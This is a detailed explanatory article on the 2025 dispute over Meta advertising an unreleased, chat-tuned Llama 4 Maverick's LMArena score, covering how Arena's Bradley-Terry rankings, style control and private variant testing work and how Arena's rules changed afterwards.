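# Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena and the benchmark-gaming accusations

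## What Meta announced and how the Arena ranking works

Llama 4 Maverick is a large language model that Meta released on 5 April 2025. Meta advertised it with a score of 1417, then the second highest, on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. (The site began as Chatbot Arena and has been called Arena since 2026.) Within days, readers of Meta's announcement noticed that the score belonged to a different version of Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. The version that people could download ranked about thirty places lower. Meta also denied a separate accusation, made at the same time, that it had trained its models on the questions used to grade them.

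The version with the high score was listed on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" (experimental Maverick). The version Meta released is "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct" (released Maverick).

### The launch and its fine print

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models. Anyone who accepts the licence can download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and run or adapt the model on their own machines. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), presented three models. Scout, the smallest, has 109 billion parameters, and Maverick has 400 billion. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes any given piece of text. Maverick sends each token (a word or a fragment of one) through a shared block and one of 128 specialised blocks, so only about 17 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes it cheap to run for its size.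 The third model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, was still in training, though Meta had already used it to help train the smaller two. Meta later abandoned Behemoth because of poor performance, according to *llama 4*, Lockwood's page of notes on the model family.

Much of the case for Maverick rested on ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Meta reported that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on these. Many readers gave more weight to the Arena score. *Llama 4* (2025), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, called it the flagship result of the release. Meta cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" as proof of Maverick's value for money.

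Meta did partly disclose that the Arena model was different. Its announcement called the model an "experimental chat version", the small print described the Arena entry as "optimized for conversationality", and the label on Arena included the word "Experimental". But as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, Meta did not plainly state that the result came from a model other than the freely available one. The omission matters more for an open-weight release than for a chatbot that people can only use through a website. Developers choosing between open models want to know how good the version they can download is, and the score of 1417 belonged to a different version.

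### How a battle works

In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt on any subject and in any language. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, so a model gains nothing from its maker's reputation.

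*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the people who built the site, describes two further precautions. A keyword filter removes conversations that mention a model or company by name, since a chatbot that identifies itself would spoil the blind test. The site also favours pairs of models with similar strength, where the winner is harder to predict and extra votes are the most useful.

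Visitors vote without a rubric. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over grading because strangers would never apply a rubric consistently, while anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. In their data, which ran to January 2024, the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so a typical vote rested on one question and one pair of answers. Nobody checks whether the winning answer was correct. The paper reports that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but the votes still measure preference, and accuracy affects them only as far as the voter notices it and cares about it.

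Arena users write their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions that could leak into a model's training data. This is a large advantage over a fixed exam, and the builders gave it as a main reason for having a live site. A developer can still study what voters like and train a model to supply it.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ordering competitors who have met in pairs. Each model gets a single number for its strength, its Arena score. If R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B, the probability that A wins a battle is

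P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal scores give a probability of 1/2. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25; ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of its battles against the weaker model. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%, or odds of ten to one. With a ten-point lead, the stronger model wins only about 51.4% of the time.

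The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are conventions from chess. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the site's first blog post, used the base-10 curve, and *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (Zhu, 2024) reproduces Arena code with a default scale of 400. The 2024 paper writes the same curve with the natural exponential, 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)). Multiplying its coefficients ξ by 400/ln 10, roughly 174, converts them to the chess scale.

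Arena estimates the scores from the votes by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that would have made the votes actually cast most probable. With only two models, this amounts to solving the formula for the gap. If A won 64 battles out of 100, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log10(64/36), or about 100 points. With many models, Arena fits all the gaps at once, and indirect evidence counts. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is placed about 200 points above C, which implies that A would win 76% of their battles, even if the two have never met. A new model can therefore be ranked without facing every other model.

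In the fit, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. The site shows some pairs far more often than others, so the paper's method gives each vote less weight the more common its pair is, which keeps frequent match-ups from dominating the result.

Every score also has a margin of error. Under the paper's rule, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin lies above its own, so models too close to separate can share a rank. Second place therefore means that exactly one competitor was clearly ahead, which in April 2025 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

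People still call these numbers "Elo" scores, as Meta did, after the chess rating system that Arena first used. Elo updates a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight, which suits human players because their skill changes. LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. It reasoned that most language models stay fixed once they are finished, so the order of the battles should not matter and one calculation can use the whole history. This assumption holds only if each entry on the board is one unchanging model. Until then, LMSYS had pooled the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap at which the formula predicts that the March version would win about 57% of battles between them. Arena therefore had direct evidence, well over a year before Llama 4, that voters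 could rate two models sold under one name noticeably differently.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A score of 1417 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with others on the same leaderboard. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post introducing the site's open-source ranking code, includes an example in which experimental Maverick has 1067 points and the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1098. Both scores are some 300 points lower than on the April leaderboard because the example uses a different batch of battles and a different zero point.

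### The week after the launch

Meta released Llama 4 on a Saturday. That day, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was second on Arena, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. He later added a correction saying that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released and that he had missed the phrase in the announcement, which suggests that even a careful reader could overlook it.

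Over the weekend, others also noticed that the Arena model differed from the released one, some from the small print and some from the model's behaviour. Testers found that Maverick on Arena answered very differently from Maverick on commercial hosting services, even when they used the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) that Meta recommended. On Monday 7 April, Interconnects explained that "it is just a different model" and called it a major slight to Meta's community not to release the version behind the company's main marketing claim. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), which credits TechCrunch with first reporting the note about conversationality, brought the story to a wider audience.

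Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied to The Verge the same day, writing that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and describing experimental Maverick as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". She added that Meta had now released its open-source version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customise it. Gabriel confirmed that the two models were different but didn't address the complaint that Meta had used one to advertise the other.

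Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also posted on 7 April. He denied the separate charge of training on test sets, and blamed the uneven quality users were reporting on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. He was probably at least partly right about the hosting. On launch day, Willison got pages of looping nonsense from Scout through one service, and later a short but sensible answer to the same prompt through another. But fixing the hosting could not have removed the differences between the released Maverick and the experimental version.

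Arena issued a statement two days after the release, according to The Verge. It published more than 2,000 battles for anyone to inspect and promised to add the released version of Maverick to the leaderboard. Arena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expects developers to, and "should have made it clearer" that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said it would therefore update its rules "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future".

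The passages of Arena's statement that Willison and The Verge quote contain no apology, though some press reports said Arena had apologised. Arena blamed Meta, and came closest to admitting fault of its own when it promised new rules. These were arguably needed, since The Verge and heise online both noted that the existing rules did not expressly forbid customised entries. Arena did not accuse Meta of bad faith, and its word "confusion" was a mild description of what had happened.

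The released version of Maverick was then added to the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd by 12 April. Willison had already told The Verge that the advertised score was worthless to him: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

### Four practices that the dispute ran together

People soon used "gaming the benchmarks" to describe everything that Meta had done or might have done. *llama does not look good 4 anything*, a long post on the forum LessWrong from the same week, was more careful than most and reserved "cheating" for something worse than tuning a model to do well on Arena. Four practices should be considered separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

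- A developer can advertise a variant that it does not release, using one model's score to promote another, as Meta did with experimental Maverick.
- In best-of-N selection, a developer tests N variants and publishes only the highest score, which will tend to flatter the winner because luck helps decide which variant comes out on top.
- A developer can use different variants for different benchmarks, say a chatty one where people vote and a terser one where a program marks the answers, so that no single model achieves all the advertised results.
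- Test-set training means deliberately training a model on the questions that will later grade it, a charge that concerns exams with fixed questions and not Arena, where users write their own prompts.

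## How the chat-tuned variant won votes and where the released model ranked

Outsiders got their first good look at how experimental Maverick won votes when Arena published more than 2,000 battles in April 2025. According to The Decoder, the model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis, which suggested that Meta had tuned it for this benchmark.

### The same prompts, two Mavericks

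Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared the two versions directly. They had no access to experimental Maverick, so they took its answers from the published battles and ran the same prompts through released Maverick. For each pair of answers, they had a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge which one showed more of a given trait, such as enthusiasm. They then computed a "strength" for each trait:

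strength = κ × relevance, where κ = (p − 0.5) / 0.5

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other, and p is the share of those picks that went to experimental Maverick. A strength of 1 means the judge picked experimental Maverick every time, and −1 means it picked released Maverick every time. A value near 0 means the trait does not distinguish the two models.

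Experimental Maverick scored 0.97 for greater verbosity, 0.96 for using more bold and italics, 0.95 for both enthusiasm and actively engaging with the user, and 0.94 for personal pronouns. A strength of 0.97 implies that its answer was wordier in at least 97 pairs out of 100. An AI judge may misread tone, but it is unlikely to make many mistakes about which of two answers is longer or has more bold text. Experimental Maverick was also less formal (−0.37) and somewhat worse at following a requested output format (−0.14).

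When asked "what time is it?", experimental Maverick gave several bulleted options with bold text and emojis but never answered the question, according to Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models. A chatbot without a clock could have said in one sentence that it couldn't tell the time. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* mentions an answer that used family reunions to explain queries, keys and values, which a language model uses to relate words to one another. FastML called the model "yappy" and said it also made things up.

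Arena's voters had long favoured many of these traits. Findeis and colleagues applied the same measure to 10,000 English-language battles from the summer of 2024 to see which traits went with winning. Structured formatting had the strongest link (0.17), followed by length (0.16), both ahead of factual correctness (0.11). Giving more examples and sounding more confident also went with winning, while conciseness (−0.09) and admitting uncertainty (−0.05) went with losing. These are only correlations, and they are far weaker than the differences between the two Mavericks, but they suggest that a model could gain votes by writing at length and with confidence, as well as by being accurate.

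Accurate answers don't always win. Surge AI describes a battle in which the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. This example shows that voters can miss a plain error, but not how often they do. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is hard to reconcile with the good agreement between voters and experts that Arena's builders had reported, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in discrediting free volunteer votes.

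### Style control

Arena's team already knew about the taste for long answers. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, an adjustment meant to separate what a model says from how it presents it. The method adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·Z))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, Z is a list of the differences in style between their two answers, and γ is a list of weights, one for each kind of difference. The original version had four: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is relative to the total,

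(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

so that 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the features so that their weights could be compared.

Arena estimates the strengths and the weights together, from all the battles. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the weight on length rises, and a model that wins mainly by writing more gets a lower strength. In the 2024 data, this adjustment lowered OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

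In April 2025, the month Llama 4 launched, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and tone. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify only the chatbots' side of each conversation, giving each chatbot one of five tones from very negative to very positive. The table gives the weights from both fits.

| Feature | 2024 fit | 2025 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
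| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji count | – | −0.004 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |

Length has by far the largest effect in both fits. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit lead in length raises a model's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 56%, which is worth a little over 40 points on the Arena scale. Formatting has a much smaller effect once length is accounted for, because formatted answers are usually also long. The weight on lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length.

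Emojis have practically zero weight in the fit, and this didn't change when Chen and colleagues removed length and formatting from it. This is surprising, because people often cited emojis as one of experimental Maverick's tricks, and Surge AI lists them among the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard. Emojis may still win votes by making an answer seem cheerful, in which case the tone weights would include that effect.

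Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask for insults and enjoy them. These raw win rates overstate the effect of tone, since models that write cheerfully may also write more or may be better overall. When the fit includes length and formatting, the tone weights are small.

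The Decoder reported that style control moved experimental Maverick from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307. Style control recalculates every model's score, so the drop from 1417 to 1307 does not mean that style was worth 110 points. Chen and colleagues reported that experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell when the adjustment also covered tone and emojis, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose writing is more restrained, rose.

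### Where the released model ranked

The released Maverick model ranked 32nd on 12 April. Copies of the leaderboard that circulated at the time give it a score of about 1273, and 23rd place under style control. FastML describes it as just behind Athene and Hunyuan, two little-known models, and just ahead of GPT-4o-mini, which fits a ranking in this region. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it also trailed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. By the end of April it had slipped to 35th, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with Meta's chief executive. Arena has since published the full history of its leaderboards, with and without style control, where anyone can check the exact figures.

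With 1417 for one version and 1273 for the other, the gap is 144 points. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a win rate:

1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.437) ≈ 0.70

Experimental Maverick should therefore have won about 70% of battles against the model Meta released. If each score were off by ten points, in opposite directions, the expected win rate would still be between 67% and 72%. For the two versions of GPT-4 that LMSYS had pooled, it was 57%.

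Neighbouring models on the leaderboard were almost evenly matched, with fewer than five points between them on average, so the fall of thirty places was less severe than it sounds. A low rank is also weak evidence of low ability. The Decoder pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same leaderboard. The 70% win rate better measures how misleading the advertised score was, because it directly compares the model Meta advertised with the one people could download.

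### How much of the gap style explains

The simplest explanation for the experimental version's votes is that Meta taught it to write in the way that voters like. But even with style control applied, Arena ranked experimental Maverick fifth and released Maverick 23rd, which suggests that the two versions differed in more than style or that style control measures style imperfectly.

Under the weights in the 2025 fit, leading by one unit in length, headers, lists and bold text together adds about 52 points. To account for 144 points, experimental Maverick would have had to lead released Maverick by an average of nearly three units on all four, a large gap if a unit is a standard deviation. So either the adjustment misses part of the experimental model's style or the two models also differed in substance.

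Style control probably misses some effects of style. Findeis and colleagues found that the two versions differed almost as much in enthusiasm, engagement and use of pronouns as in length, and the original style control has no term for the first three. The later version covers tone, but only in five coarse categories, and it has nothing for humour or for addressing the user directly. Style control also applies one average weight to all models, which may fit an extreme case badly. Arena keeps finding effects that it had not modelled. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added two more terms to the regression, one of them for a tendency to favour the answer on the left in a new type of battle.

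The adjustment can also remove too much. LMSYS warned that length and quality may go together, for instance when a model explains its reasoning step by step, so penalizing length may partly penalize helpfulness. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena, found that the effects of formatting, length and language overlap heavily. It treats the idea that such adjustments bring a ranking closer to real capability as a hypothesis to test against outside leaderboards. Neither experimental Maverick's unadjusted second place nor its adjusted fifth place can therefore be treated as its true rank.

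The little evidence about substance does not favour experimental Maverick. It was worse at following a requested format. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, found its character "juvenile" and the released model "quite smart", with a reasonable tone. One critic's impressions are not conclusive, but they make it more likely that the rest of the gap came mostly from aspects of style that Arena had not measured. Nobody outside Meta can run the obvious test, which is to give both versions the same mathematics and coding exams, because Meta never released the experimental weights.

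Meta has also never explained how it tuned the model, including what data it used, whether that data included votes or conversations from Arena, and whether some of the chattiness came from special instructions to the model. It has not explained how it chose this variant either, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before the launch.

Mark Zuckerberg came closest to an explanation in his interview with Patel at the end of April. He said that it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released model had "no tuning for that at all". His account makes the high score sound more like the aim, whereas Meta's spokesperson had made it sound like a by-product. He cited this as a reason to distrust Arena, which he considered easy to game, and added that optimising too much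 for such benchmarks had made Meta's own products worse. By his reasoning, the score that Meta had advertised was poor evidence of the model's quality.

### Whether the label was enough

Lambert objected that Meta had withheld the model, and he also called the advertised results "fake". That overstates the problem, since real users cast the votes and the score was accurate for the model that earned it. He argued more convincingly that Meta had hurt itself. The chatty version was the easiest one to find and talk to, so it damaged the reputation of the released model, which he thought was decent. He also warned that other open models had climbed Arena's ranking in ways that weakened their mathematics and coding.

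Willison told The Verge that he was kicking himself for having missed the small print. Meta's defence is that the small print existed and that the entry's name on Arena included "Experimental". But readers could learn little from that word, because such labels were common. FastML estimated that about half of the models on the leaderboard were labelled "experimental", "preview" or something similar, as were four of the top five in a screenshot that Willison posted on 17 April. (Experimental Maverick, whose score would have put it second, was no longer among the five.) Two of those four, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were Google models that developers could already use. A reader who knew the leaderboard well could reasonably have taken "Experimental" to mean an early version of an available model, and had no reason to suspect a separate model that Meta would keep to itself.

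## Private testing of many variants and Arena's changed rules

Before the launch, Meta privately tested 27 unreleased variants on Arena, which ran them under anonymous labels and shared the results only with Meta. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that count in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which was published at the end of April 2025 and later accepted by the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They argued that a few large companies could test many variants, publish the best score and drop the rest, and that this had distorted the ranking. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, lists Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton and Stanford among the researchers' institutions. Cohere's own models compete on Arena, so some of the researchers had a stake in the argument.

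### Finding the private variants

Arena leaves private battles out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues looked for the variants on the site. Between January and March 2025, their script took part in 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards battles in which a model does so, which also kept the script's votes out of the ranking. Models with labels such as "kronus", "polus" and "gaia" identified themselves as Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers found 27 of these on the main leaderboard and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, 43 in all. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and Amazon had seven.

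A model's answers about its identity are imperfect evidence of who made it. Seven of Meta's 27 variants, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", gave only 18 identifying answers in total. Other companies also build on Llama, and an Nvidia model in the same sample identified itself as Llama Nemotron. But many of the other variants each gave dozens of consistent answers (73 for kronus), and Arena disputed much of the study but not the count of 27.

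The count shows that Meta tested many variants, but not what it did with the results. Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores and did not match any label to experimental Maverick. One candidate is "spider". Most of the variants answered the researchers' question in a few words, while spider's reply described the question as "refreshingly direct" and ran to a long paragraph, much as experimental Maverick's replies tended to do. This resemblance does not prove that they were the same model. Some of the 27 may have been versions of Scout, or experiments unrelated to choosing a model for the launch.

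Some later work claims more than the evidence supports. For example, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, write that Meta tested 27 variants and "released the best". Meta did not release the model with the high score, and it has not published the scores that would show whether that model beat the other variants.

### How much luck can add

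Best-of-N selection, in which a developer tests N variants and publishes only the highest score, raises the published score even when the variants are identical. If a developer enters N copies of one model, different voters judge each copy on different prompts, so the scores scatter around the model's true strength and the highest usually lies above it. If F(x) is the probability that one copy scores below x, the probability that all N do is F(x)^N, which is smaller. The published score is therefore, on average, an overestimate.

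The size of the overestimate depends on the number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error of an Arena score after n votes is about

(400 / ln 10) × (2 / √n) ≈ 347 / √n points

or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 equal models lies, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above their true strength. With a standard error of 5.6 points, which takes about 3,850 votes, the gain from luck is

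2.0 × 5.6 ≈ 11 points

and after 3,000 votes it is about 13. For luck alone to produce the 144-point gap between the two Mavericks, the standard error would have to be 72 points, as if Arena had scored each variant on about 23 votes.

Arena and its critics nearly agree on how many points testing many variants can add. In its reply to the study, Arena estimated that 50 tests and 3,000 votes would add about 11 points. Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but their approximation, √(2 ln N) standard errors, is too high for so few variants. The exact average under their assumptions is about 14 points.

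The dispute was over a much larger number, which came from a simulation. For their main simulation, Singh and colleagues drew the strength of each variant from a bell curve centred on 1200 and kept the highest. The preprint's main text puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, but its appendix describes the same simulation as showing a gain of 50 points for 20. Both results can't come from the same bell curve, because ten draws yield 100 points only if the standard deviation is about 65, and 20 draws yield 50 points only if it is about 27. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depended entirely on the spread the researchers had chosen, and the two results support that objection. Nobody can use either number to estimate how much testing helped experimental Maverick without knowing how widely Meta's variants differed.

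The researchers also tried the strategy on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena complained that the study had left out the margins of error, which were ±27 points for the first copy and roughly ±20 for the second. If these are the usual 95% margins, two equal models would differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time. Arena was therefore right that the test showed nothing beyond ordinary noise, but best-of-N selection works by exploiting that noise, so overlapping margins don't refute the researchers' argument.

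Arena also pointed out that luck affects a listed model's score less as new votes come in, but developers advertise their scores at launch. Arena said it used to list a privately tested model once the model had received 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A launch score could therefore include the votes that had led the developer to pick that variant. If 27 equally strong models had 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one would start out 15 or 16 points too high.

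In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the first-ranked model was winning 58% of its battles against the 20th. That corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place, so a lucky 11 points could move a model up three or four places. They also note that Arena no longer lets models tie for a rank. Their main result is a proof that entering copies of a model can improve a developer's best rank even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because each copy is another chance at a lucky score. In their set-up every copy appears on the public board, so the advantage doesn't depend on secrecy.

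Yang and Chen point out that variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to lower such estimates. In their scenarios, 27 related variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent tries. But they modelled fixed exams, where every variant answers the same questions. On Arena each variant has its own battles, so the reduction is probably smaller. Even without private testing, some luck would remain, because sorting noisy scores tends to put models with favourable errors at the top (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026).

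### Choosing a variant that voters prefer

Luck can account for only about a tenth of the 144 points, so most of the gap must reflect a real preference among voters. Private testing may still have contributed to the gap, because a developer that tries a chatty variant and a terse one learns which one voters prefer. In a small example from the Aya tests, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If the margins of error were like those in the first test, a 38-point gap is more than noise would usually produce.

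Singh and colleagues count this kind of gain as bias too. In their appendix, testing 50 variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points yields a "bias" of about 56 points, most of which would remain however many more votes were collected. Arena replied in *Feedback on Figure 7* that helping a developer select its best model "is part of a benchmark's job". Arena has the stronger argument about the score, because if voters really do prefer the chosen variant, its high score is mostly accurate, which is why more votes wouldn't remove it.

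Arena defended the testing by arguing that developers and the community both benefit when it identifies the best model. This depends on the public getting the variant that won. The developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model, so they did not share in the benefit.

Private testing also gave developers data. Arena's policy at the time was to share up to 20% of the votes from a private test with the developer, and a developer that ran the model on its own servers could record every prompt. To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena battles. Their win rates against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The increase from the first to the last is the study's widely quoted relative gain of 112%. The three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on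 MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so the improvement did not carry over to that test.

Arena objected that these win rates came from ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, not from human votes. The objection is fair, and the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* now specifies ArenaHard. The experiment still makes it plausible that a developer could use Arena data to learn voters' tastes, but it isn't evidence that Meta did so.

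The two sides also disagreed about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and inferred that Arena had told only some developers about the option. Arena replied that anyone could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison is weaker than it looks because Cohere had entered at least some of the nine for the study and, according to the researchers, had never tested a private variant before. The Decoder reported that Arena acknowledged the support it could offer developers might vary.

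### Whether the 2024 rules already excluded experimental Maverick

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, and the version that LMSYS (2024) updated on 31 May describes the procedure. Arena adds an unreleased model under an anonymous label, collects votes until the rating settles or the developer withdraws the model, then shares the result privately and removes the model. But that version does not mention that one developer may test dozens of variants at once, which was the researchers' main concern.

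In the same document, LMSYS promised that the public leaderboard would "only include models that are accessible to other third parties". A model could qualify through open weights, a public API (which lets other programs use the model) or a public service such as Google's Bard. Meta had not published the weights of experimental Maverick and did not mention an API in its defence. On a plain reading of the rule, the model counted as unreleased, and Arena was supposed to keep its scores private.

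If being available for chat on Arena had been enough to make experimental Maverick a public service, the rule would have been meaningless, since every model on the leaderboard is available there. Arena's later rules also create a separate route for models available only on Arena, which would have been unnecessary if such access had already been enough.

The rules let a developer tune a model for voters as much as it liked, provided that the public could then use that model. Press reports that the rules did not forbid customised models were correct but missed this condition. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena wrote that it had "always been our policy to only publish the results for publicly available models". Yet only weeks earlier, Arena had published a second-place result for a model that was not publicly available.

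Arena shares the fault because it controlled the list, had a rule that excluded the entry, and had reason to ask what Meta was going to release when it saw the label "Experimental". Its complaint that Meta should have been clearer suggests that it had assumed the tested and released models were the same. If so, it listed the entry because it failed to check, not to favour Meta. Meta is more responsible because it knew the models differed and chose to advertise the score.

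### What Arena changed

Arena has rewritten its policy several times since then. The table compares the 2024 text with LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* (mid-2025), Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated on 30 April 2026), and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* (the version in force by autumn 2026).

| Policy | Models that qualify for the leaderboard | Several private variants | Scores based on private testing |
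|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Open weights, public API or public service | Not mentioned | No special label |
| Mid-2025 | The same, with fuller definitions of each | Explicitly permitted | No special label |
| April 2026 | The same, plus early release on Arena | Explicitly permitted | Preliminary until enough fresh votes |
| Autumn 2026 | First-party models available worldwide, plus early release on Arena | Explicitly permitted | Preliminary until enough fresh votes |

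The mid-2025 version of Arena's rules did little to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case. It required models to be "generally available to the public", which was close to the old rule, but didn't require developers to release the same model they had tested. The main additions responded to Singh and colleagues, who had found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models while officially retiring only 47. Arena now promised to keep a public list of retired models and to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025.

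Arena's 2026 early-release rule fits the Maverick case best. A developer may now have a score published before the model is available elsewhere if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks of the score. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. Under these rules, Meta could have listed experimental Maverick only by promising to release it.

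The written confirmation applies only to early releases. Neither 2026 text requires it when a developer tests a model privately, releases it and then has it listed in the ordinary way. In those cases, Arena relies on the preliminary label and on votes collected after the release. If users are voting on the public version, those votes will expose any difference between it and the privately tested model, but only after the launch-day publicity.

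The preliminary label is a sensible way to deal with lucky scores. In April 2025 Arena proposed to label a score "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The 2026 rules apply the label to every privately tested model, but they require "enough" fresh votes to remove it instead of 2,000. A rating can count as stable after as few as 1,000 votes, although Arena says it typically collects more. At 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, and the top score among 27 equally good models would be about 22 points too high by luck.

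Arena promises the public less data in its newer texts. The commitment to share every vote behind the leaderboard is gone, and Arena now says it periodically shares portions of its data, though it may still publish more than its policy requires. The 20% limit on what a developer receives from a private test is also gone. Arena says it shares these conversations to help developers improve their models, so a developer can openly use private testing to learn what voters like.

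Arena has not adopted the two reforms that would have addressed best-of-N selection most directly. Singh and colleagues wanted a public limit on the number of variants and for every tested variant's score to stay visible. Without that disclosure, readers cannot correct a score for the number of attempts behind it. Yang and Chen therefore propose asking how many hidden variants there would have to be before a published lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, which outsiders don't know either.

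Hays and colleagues suggest a different remedy, in which each developer ranks its own models and Arena uses that ranking to check the votes. If a model outscores one that its developer ranked higher, both receive the lower of the two scores. Extra copies then bring almost no advantage, because a lucky copy cannot raise the developer's best score. The method covers models on the public board, so Arena would have to extend it to private tests.

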